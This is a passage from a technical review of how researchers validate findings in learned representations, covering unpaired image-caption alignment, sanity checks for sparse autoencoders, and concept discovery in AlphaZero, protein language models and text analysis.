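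Zhao and colleagues also prove that the correct match is the unique best one if all the similarities differ and both models put them in the same order. This generalises the first cat example, but it doesn't explain the improvement from using ranks. Raw similarities would also give the correct match in that case, because a sum of products is largest when both lists are in the same order. Ranks probably help when the orders only partly agree, because they prevent a few extreme values from dominating the total.

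### From classes to single captions

In October 2026, Schnaus and colleagues moved from classes to individual images and captions. They divided a large collection of captioned photographs, COCO, so that no image in the training data had its own caption there. Their method, GeoWarP, has three steps:

1. Draw random batches of images and captions, divide each batch into 30 clusters, and match the clusters by their pattern of similarities. Repeat this 30 times and average the results into a rough map.
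2. Use the map to pair 10,000 images with 10,000 captions, one to one, so that the total similarity is as large as possible.
3. Find the rotation that brings these pairs closest together, then return to step 2, for 100 rounds.

The third step has an exact solution. If the rows of X and Y are the paired vectors, and XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition (two rotations and a stretch), then the best rotation is UVᵀ.

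Over 21 pairs of image and language models, the average ranking error was 0.154, which means that about 6,200 of COCO's 40,504 test captions would rank above the right one. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, about 24 would. But the coarse arrangement was often right. Sorting CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class name gave 69.1% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for the 2025 method with the same two models. The method also worked, less accurately, when the captions and images came from different collections, so it does not depend on hidden image-caption pairs.

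Schnaus and colleagues compared the amount of agreement at different scales and found that coarse clusters of images and captions agree more consistently than local neighbourhoods do. Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement grows as models improve. Both findings can be true, despite seeming to conflict, if broad groups match well in all models while only the agreement on neighbours keeps growing.

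Balestriero and LeCun reran GeoWarP on one of the model pairs and got the same results. It failed in half of the runs with a language model they had trained to predict the next token. It did much better with a text model they had trained to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same photograph, reaching a ranking error of 0.018 and 86% on CIFAR-10. They also prove, for an idealised case, that models trained this way on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation. But GeoWarP's success with this text model still depends partly on paired data, because training the model requires knowing which texts describe the same photograph, and some of the texts came from a captioning model trained on image–text pairs.

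In November, Yin and colleagues tested several methods on 21 pairs of models with five random seeds each. They counted a run as failed if its ranking error was above 0.05. The last column shows how often the nearest class name was right, averaged over ten image collections.

| Method | Ranking error | Failed runs | Images named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 of 105 | 3.2% |
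| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 of 105 | 6.2% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% |
| Pooled models | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% |
| Rotation fitted to true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% |

Their own method, in the fourth row, pools the models before matching. All the image models process the same images, so the method can join their vectors for each image end to end and compress the result to 768 numbers. It does the same for the text models, then matches the two pooled representations with Wasserstein Procrustes. Pooling seems to cancel some of the peculiarities of individual models, since the pooled representations have a CKA score of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for pairs of individual models. The method also worked for English and Chinese sentences, where the nearest sentence was the right translation 89.5% of the time. A rotation fitted to known translations achieved 92.9%.

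Pooling did not help match medical images, such as X-rays, or molecules to their descriptions. The ranking errors were 0.51 for medical images and 0.52 for molecules, no better than chance, although rotations fitted to true pairs achieved 0.15 and 0.06. So a usable rotation existed in each case, but the method's objective gave the wrong maps a higher score, as in the example where swapping cats and dogs fitted better.

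Yin and colleagues can often detect such failures without known pairs by checking whether maps fitted to other models produce the same matches. On COCO, this check separated good maps from bad ones with a score of 0.974, where guessing gives 0.5. Agreement was also close to chance for the medical images and the molecules. However, the cut-off for agreement does not transfer reliably between datasets. One chosen on COCO using known pairs rejected 13 of 20 successful maps on another set of captioned images.

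## How can a finding be tested without ground truth?

Comparing several maps or training runs exposes unstable results, but it misses mistakes that every run repeats. To catch those, researchers need to compare the results with something outside the method. Four substitutes for ground truth can serve this purpose.

| Test | What researchers do | What success supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
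| Planted truth | Build artificial data from known features and try to recover them | The method can find features of this kind | Whether real activations resemble the artificial ones |
| Random control | Repeat the analysis on an untrained network, or with random parts in the method | The score depends on something learned | What the network or method learned |
| Held-back annotations | Find features without labels, then compare them with labels | The features match concepts that people recorded | Concepts nobody recorded, or that always occur together |
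| Intervention | Change a feature and observe the output | The feature can affect the output | Which of several related names is right |

Researchers have applied all four to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations of 100 numbers each. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ of length one and computed

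x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. They then trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. Nobody has such information about a real network, so the test was generous in this respect. To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest direction in the SAE.

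In the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones), explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 planted features had a match above 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of exactly 20 features for every activation. BatchTopK can use more features for some activations than for others, which gives training more ways to reduce the error with the wrong directions. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible. Equal frequencies also helped, because every feature appeared often enough to matter. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to recover the dictionary, so a lack of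 information does not explain why the other designs failed.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can reconstruct so much with so few correct features because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so ignoring them barely affects reconstruction.

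One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that good reconstruction guarantees correct features, but the recovery rates may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but their artificial activations were unusually crowded, with 20 features sharing 100 dimensions. Their SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 features in 2,304 dimensions. On the other hand, the planted features occurred independently, and real ones don't. TopK again did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. When 20 features could be active, its average similarity to the planted features was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

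TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of TopK came about as close to the original as partly random versions of other designs did to theirs. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder was likewise far more repeatable on artificial data than on a real model. Planted tests are therefore more useful for ruling out methods than for choosing between them.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

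Korznikov and colleagues built those partly random versions to find out how much of an SAE's score depends on what it learns. They used three kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the SAE's directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

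If the standard scores measure meaningful features, an ordinary SAE should easily beat all three. The scores included how well a description predicts a feature's activity and how well a single feature detects a labelled concept. A third score tests fact editing by replacing some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. This score averages the success at changing one fact and at preserving the others.

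The best baseline for interpretability scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The best baseline scored 0.69 against the SAE's 0.72 for detection, or probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Because the best baseline for each measure was not always the same one, these scores can overstate how closely any single baseline matches the SAE. The table lists the baselines separately for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

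| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, over three layers in two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing.

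Guessing gives 0.5 in the probing test, so the frozen decoder beat guessing by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE. In the editing test, an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5, since it would change none of the targeted facts and preserve all the others. The frozen decoder's advantage over that score was only a quarter of the trained SAE's. On the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing, so it means little that the baselines came close.

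Some of these baselines can also learn more than you would expect from their names. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because nearly all directions in 2,304 dimensions are close to perpendicular to that start. A soft-frozen direction can therefore become fairly similar to a real feature. Interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the encoder can still learn meaningful patterns of activity when the decoder is frozen. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

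Tightening the limit on the soft-frozen directions, so that they had to keep a similarity of 0.95 to their starting points, lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The size of the dictionary probably explains much of why the scores stayed high. The SAEs had 73,728 features, and the probing test uses labels to pick the best one, so some random features will match a concept by luck. The editing test uses labels to choose a whole set of features, which can work together even if none of them means anything alone. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend publishing the baselines next to every new design.

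### Untrained networks

A second kind of control randomises the network being analysed rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual starting vector, so a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

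Fuzzing scores measured how well descriptions fitted the features. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

An untrained network can produce features that are easy to name because it still receives real text. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of directions, x = Dz. Multiplying them by a random table of weights W gives

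Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths z are the same, so they are just as sparse. Heap and colleagues give this as one possible explanation, though real networks also contain nonlinear steps. It fits their examples, in which one feature from a randomised network responded to "small" and another to "tasks". These descriptions are accurate, but they reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

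To detect the difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "small" has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an H of about 2.08. In trained networks, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It stayed low in the random ones. A high H isn't enough by itself, because the noise control had that too. But the trained network also had features with both a high H and an accurate description, which are better candidates for learned concepts.

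Other scores separate trained from untrained networks more clearly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B both before and after the model was trained. Single SAE features detected labelled concepts much better on the trained model than on the untrained one, where they did no better than the raw coordinates of the activations.

The trained model also did much better in the test that starts with a probe for professions that relies partly on gender. The score for removing the gender features is

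(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If removing 20 features raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained only on profession reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. Removing random features would seldom achieve this, because the information about professions has to be left intact. Interpretability scores, by contrast, were only slightly higher for the trained model.

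The untrained network scored higher than the trained one on one test in the collection. This test removes the features most relevant to one category and gives a higher score for reducing the accuracy of that category's probe but not the others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because probes on an untrained network are less accurate to begin with. The same caution applies to the results where the trained network scored higher. A probe that used the whole activation was right 94% of the time on the trained network and 84% on the untrained one, so part of the difference comes from the network rather than the SAE.

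### Annotations held back until the end

Outperforming a random control doesn't show what a feature means. To test that, researchers can find features without using labels and then check them against labels, much as Chaudhuri and colleagues did with the measured head angles of their mice.

In June 2026, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for photographs. One collection came with 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the breast, and another with 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained SAEs on the vectors that the image models CLIP and DINOv2 compute for these photographs, then compared the images that activated each feature with the images that had each label. The match is

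F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of images with both the label and the active feature, FP the number with only the active feature, and FN the number with only the label.

Because SAEs often split a concept across several features, up to three features could be matched to a concept together. Suppose 100 photographs show a horse, one feature is active on 60 of them, another is active on the remaining 40, and neither is active on any other photograph. The first feature alone has an F1 of 0.75, and the pair has an F1 of 1. The method picks the best feature, sets aside the images it covers, and then looks for the feature that best fits the rest. This works much better than combining the features that individually match best. With ten features allowed, one SAE beat an untrained SAE by 0.40 with this method, but by only 0.16 with the ten best individual matches.

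Subtracting the untrained SAE's score is essential because the labels are used to choose the best matches from as many as 4,096 features. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew. All the trained SAEs scored well below a linear probe, so they had isolated only part of the information in the vectors.

A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labeled thing. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They changed one attribute of a bird in 2,933 pairs and removed one kind of object in 2,534. A feature for umbrellas should switch off when the umbrella disappears and the rest of the scene stays the same.

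Both the label matches and the responses to edits clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. The responses to edits were near zero for both controls. Of three older measures, one hardly distinguished the trained SAEs from the controls, and another distinguished them on only one collection. On the third, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

The two new measures sometimes gave conflicting results. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's vectors for birds, the label matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the responses to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries apparently contained more features that coincided with an attribute without depending on it. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderately sized dictionaries and testing the matches with edits.

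The edits were not perfect. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7%. Features matched to attributes that an edit should not have changed still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for objects. Faulty edits may explain some of these switches, and features that respond to more than one thing may explain others.

The labels caused problems too. For birds with orange upperparts, three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched features counted as errors because the orange was on the underside. These features seem to respond to orange plumage in general. For purple underparts, none of the top four photographs was correct, probably because the collection contains few examples. A low score can therefore come from a poor feature, a narrow label or a rare concept.

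Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided faulty labels by generating their own text. They used a small grammar to produce 382,459 SAE training sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often to test whether the methods confused the two.

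Mueller and colleagues analysed Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most SAE features helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy. Linear probes identified the concepts best until the correlation between the two chosen concepts reached about 0.9. Since most features were specific to one concept, the researchers expected that changing a feature would not affect other concepts.

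### Changing the feature

If strengthening a feature called "positive sentiment" makes the output more positive, then its direction can cause that change rather than merely accompany positive text. But strengthening the feature may also have other effects, and the model may not need it to produce positive text.

Mueller and colleagues looked for side effects by setting the best feature for each concept to five times its highest normal value. They used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts, and defined selectivity as

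effect on the intended concept / total effect on the other concepts

The intended effect usually appeared, but with side effects. When the two chosen concepts were nearly uncorrelated, the average selectivity in Gemma-2-2B was between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on the SAE design. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine possible values, such as "past tense" and "news", so each averages about half the intended effect. Control is still much less clean than one would expect from the label-based scores. However, five times the highest normal value is an extreme setting, and the probes measured the model's internal state rather than the text it would write.

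The features' effects added up with almost no interaction. For example, if changing one feature raises the score for past tense by 2 and changing another raises it by 1, changing both raises it by 3. Such sums predicted the combined effects with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can both affect the same concept without interacting, so a lack of interaction is no evidence that either has only one meaning.

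Researchers can also remove a feature to test whether the model needs it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", using 15 SAE features that each responded mainly to one name. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73 for the right name over the wrong one. The features therefore contributed to the answer, but the model could usually answer correctly without them, since it was still right on 98% of prompts when all 15 were removed.

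More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. When the prompts changed, the features' effects could weaken a lot even if the features activated as before. This is a small study of one task in an old model, but it gives a reason to repeat interventions on new kinds of input.

A wrong name can pass an intervention test if it is closely related to the right one. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched the label "sports ball", but the four photographs that activated it most were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. If a captioning model had such a feature, strengthening it would produce captions about tennis. Many of them would mention a ball, so "sports ball" would seem correct. The experiment would show that the feature affects the captions, but "tennis" would explain the result equally well. Choosing between the names requires cases where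 they lead to different expectations.

| Test case | If the feature means "sports ball" | If it means "tennis" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ball from a picture of a tennis match | It switches off | It stays active |
| Show a football on a lawn | It is active | It is inactive |
| Strengthen it while the model describes a beach | The caption mentions a ball | The caption mentions rackets or a court |

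This is the same idea as using near misses to tell "pets" from "animals". It works only for rival names that somebody has thought of. If every ball in a collection were a tennis ball, ordinary photographs couldn't separate the two names as clearly, and researchers would have to edit images or find new ones.

### A combined procedure

Munigety recommends writing down predictions before collecting data, and treating features as candidates until an intervention supports them. Together with the other tests, this suggests the following procedure for a new SAE feature:

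1. Set aside any annotations and some of the inputs. Once the feature has a proposed name, write down at least one rival name and the results that would count against each.
2. Plant features in artificial data with about as many dimensions, active features and rare features as the real activations seem to have. Report how many the method recovers, separately for common and rare ones.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network and with random parts in the SAE, including any step that picks the best feature. Use several random seeds, and rely only on scores that clearly exceed the best control.
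4. Compare the feature with the held-back annotations, including near misses. Look at the disagreements by eye, since some will be errors in the labels.
5. Strengthen the feature within its normal range, and remove it in a separate run. Compare the effects with those of a random direction of the same length, and measure unrelated concepts as well as the intended one.
6. Test the name against its rivals on inputs where they lead to different expectations. If no input separates two names, report both.

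## Has unlabelled structure taught researchers something new?

Researchers can test a feature's name against rival names only once they have candidates to compare. Candidates are easiest to find when researchers know roughly what to expect, as they did with the head-direction ring. In another case, text descriptions of activations helped uncover faulty training data, which was a surprise. In chess, protein research and the analysis of large text collections, researchers have deliberately searched representations for things nobody knew.

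### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for concepts in the network that people lack.

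AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. From each position, the search prefers one line of play to others. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v along which the positions in the preferred line always score at least as high as those in a rejected line:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at one layer after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Among the vectors that satisfy the inequality, the method picks the one whose coordinates have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. In practice the two sides must differ by a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would qualify. The method reverses the inequality for plans that prevent something instead of bringing it about. Nobody labelled any positions, but the search's choice of one line over the other provides much of the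 information that a label would.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the concept's examples also made it better at random positions, so they taught some general chess as well.

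The researchers tested each remaining concept for novelty by trying to rebuild its direction from a limited number of basis directions, taken either from grandmasters' games or from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error at every number tested. This filter removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Passing the second filter means that a concept is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games, not that no person knows it.

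Four top grandmasters, who have all held world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
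| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because treating the concepts as independent gives at least 0.3 for this mix of rises, ties and falls. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

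A bigger problem is that the grandmaster study, unlike the student network experiment, had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. A better test would teach a player one concept and then set puzzles based on another. If the scores rose just as much, the player would have learned a general habit rather than the concept.

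### A concept without a name

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before training and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles before training, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice five moves later.

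Schut and colleagues describe the idea the puzzles share as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They acknowledge that this may not capture the whole concept and that exactly what the puzzles have in common isn't obvious. Describing the idea in words will also make it sound familiar, because existing words refer to existing ideas. They suggest that a new concept may need a new term.

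People often learn concepts this way. Someone can learn to recognise a composer's style from recordings long before they can say what defines it. They show they have learned it by responding correctly to new cases, which is also how Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters. So a direction can have a meaning that people can use even if nobody can put it into words.

The lack of a name makes the concept harder to check, however. A researcher checking the concept "pets" can think of a near miss, such as a wild dog, but has only the vector and its examples to show where the boundary of an unnamed chess concept lies. The puzzles tested whether players found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could tell positions that involve the concept from positions that don't. If several experts could do that and agreed with one another, there would be a good case for coining a word. The researchers also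 drew a graph linking the concept to named ones, such as the amount of space White controls, but these links don't define it.

There may be more such concepts to find. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers evidently organise positions in a less human way, though this doesn't show whether people could learn anything from that organisation.

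### Features of protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from millions of these chains, typically by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists want to know which patterns such a model has learned, because they have catalogued only some of the patterns that matter. For example, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a standard database of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

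In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of a small protein model, ESM-2-8M, expanding 320 coordinates per layer into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites and structural domains, from the protein database Swiss-Prot. They counted a feature as matching an annotation if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

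Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation, covering up to 143 concepts (a 2026 review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features instead). At most 46 of the model's own coordinates per layer matched an annotation, covering 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched biological concepts. Hundreds still responded to particular amino acids, but those features reflect only the input, as with the randomised language models.

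Simon and Zou used a lenient F1 score that counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. They did this because of cases like one feature that responds to just two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never responded in the wrong place, but it covered only 1.1% of the annotated amino acids, so its F1 would be about 0.02 by the ordinary method and is 1 by the lenient one. The lenient score is sensible for features that pick out part of a domain, but a match doesn't show that the feature and the annotation cover the same thing.

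Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of features. To interpret more of them, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen features, using example proteins and their Swiss-Prot entries. When Claude used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature, the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. The descriptions worked almost as well for features that matched annotations poorly. One of these features responds to a structural motif called a hexapeptide beta helix, for which Swiss-Prot has no annotation. But biologists had already named that motif, so finding it was not a biological discovery.

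Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature was strongly active on a pattern called a Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the matching annotation. A second database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif in the remaining protein, so the feature revealed a missing entry but not a new fact. A similar gap appeared for a domain found in many protein-cutting enzymes.

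A third case went beyond existing records. Simon and Zou found a feature that is active next to known binding sites in one bacterial enzyme, and used it to propose binding sites in related enzymes that had no such annotations. They say these proposals still need validation. In another experiment, strengthening features for a repeating pattern of the amino acid glycine made the model predict glycine three positions further along. Changing activations in this way shows how features affect the model's predictions, but validating the proposed binding sites requires evidence about the enzymes themselves.

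Later work has also produced candidate discoveries. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. In 2026, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied the approach to small antibody fragments, using a model fine-tuned to predict the temperature at which they lose their shape. Features linked to high temperatures corresponded to known stabilisers, such as certain chemical bonds, but also to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. The search depended on measured temperatures, and experts interpreted the features by hand. The obvious next step is to replace those amino acids and measure whether the fragments become less stable.

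### An evolutionary tree in the latent space

Distances between proteins can be informative even when no single feature has a name. Syrota and colleagues' main example of useful geodesic distances comes from *Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences* (2022), in which Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on β-lactamases, a family of enzymes that help bacteria resist antibiotics such as penicillin.

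The latent codes formed a star with several arms, and enzymes from different major groups of organisms mostly lay on different arms. Detlefsen and colleagues estimated an evolutionary tree for 200 of the sequences, inferred their ancestral sequences and placed these in the latent space. The tree's branches largely followed the arms, although a few groups were split between opposite sides of the star.

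A straight line between the tips of two arms crosses a region that contains no data. The geodesic tends to follow one arm inwards and the other outwards, much as one traces the relationship between two species through a common ancestor. Across 500 pairs of enzymes, geodesic distances correlated more strongly with distances on the evolutionary tree than straight-line distances did, especially for close and moderately distant relatives. Geodesic distances also varied less between five training runs. Their standard deviation averaged 0.11 of the mean distance, compared with 0.23 for straight-line distances.

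The VAE received no evolutionary labels, but its training data contained biological knowledge because the researchers had aligned the sequences so that corresponding positions in different proteins lined up. When an alignment kept only the positions present in one reference protein, the model reconstructed proteins from a more distant subclass much less accurately.

The confirmation isn't fully independent, since both the tree and the VAE came from protein sequences. Geodesic distance was also a reasonable substitute for a simpler measure, the number of positions at which sequences decoded from the two points differ. So the result is good evidence that straight lines through the latent space lose evolutionary information, but not that the VAE found relationships biologists could not have found by comparing sequences. Similarly, moving along a geodesic between two subclasses changed the protein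 mostly at sites that earlier research had identified.

Results for larger models are mixed. Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, compared several models with conventional methods on 114 sets of related proteins and found general agreement. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, but it builds trees from straight-line distances, which could explain part of the failure. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) designs its models to encourage a tree-like arrangement. One has extra training terms that tie latent distance to the difference between sequences. Another uses a hyperbolic latent space, where space grows so fast with distance from the centre that a branching tree fits naturally. Such models may give better trees, but finding a tree-like arrangement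 in them is less of a discovery because the researchers built it in.

### Hypotheses about text

Discoveries about text usually involve familiar concepts. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to their question. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that headlines expressing surprise attract more clicks.

HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looks for such relationships in three steps:

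1. Convert each text into a vector and train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors.
2. Select the features that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks. One way is a regression with a penalty that sets most features' weights to zero.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature from example texts.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". The first step needs no labels, but the second uses an outcome, such as clicks, which is itself a kind of label. Unlike an ordinary concept label, it doesn't require anyone to say in advance which property of the text matters. Without the outcome, the method would produce a long list of features and no reason to prefer one over another.

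On artificial data with known answers, HypotheSAEs recovered the right hypotheses better than the comparison methods, by at least 0.06 in F1. On real data, Movva and colleagues report that it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as those methods, using between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models. They found new patterns in partisan differences in speeches to the US Congress and in engagement with online headlines, both of which researchers had already studied extensively. Peng and colleagues describe a similar analysis of human ratings used to train chatbots, in which raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability.

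These hypotheses are easier to check than most claims about activations. Once a concept has a name, a person or another model can mark which texts contain it, and the researcher can test whether those marks predict the outcome. Peng and colleagues point out that the researcher then no longer needs the activations. Because the test uses the description, it can reveal the error if a feature misses half of the surprising headlines or its description is slightly wrong.

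Testing many hypotheses also risks false positives. If 1,000 features have nothing to do with clicks and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will appear significant by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues that methods for generating many hypotheses need to be combined with methods for testing many. The simplest precaution is to select features on one part of the data and test the hypotheses on another, with a significance threshold that gets stricter as the number of tests grows.

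An average over the whole collection can also hide a real effect. Suppose headlines phrased as questions get 10% more clicks in politics and 10% fewer in sport. If the two subjects are equally common and equally popular, the effects cancel out and the method will probably overlook the feature. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that researchers can specify background variables such as subject when selecting features, but they still have to know which variables to include.

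Passing these tests establishes only a correlation. Surprising headlines may get more clicks because the events they report are surprising, rather than because of their wording. An editor could test this by showing the same story to two random groups of readers and giving only one group a surprising headline.
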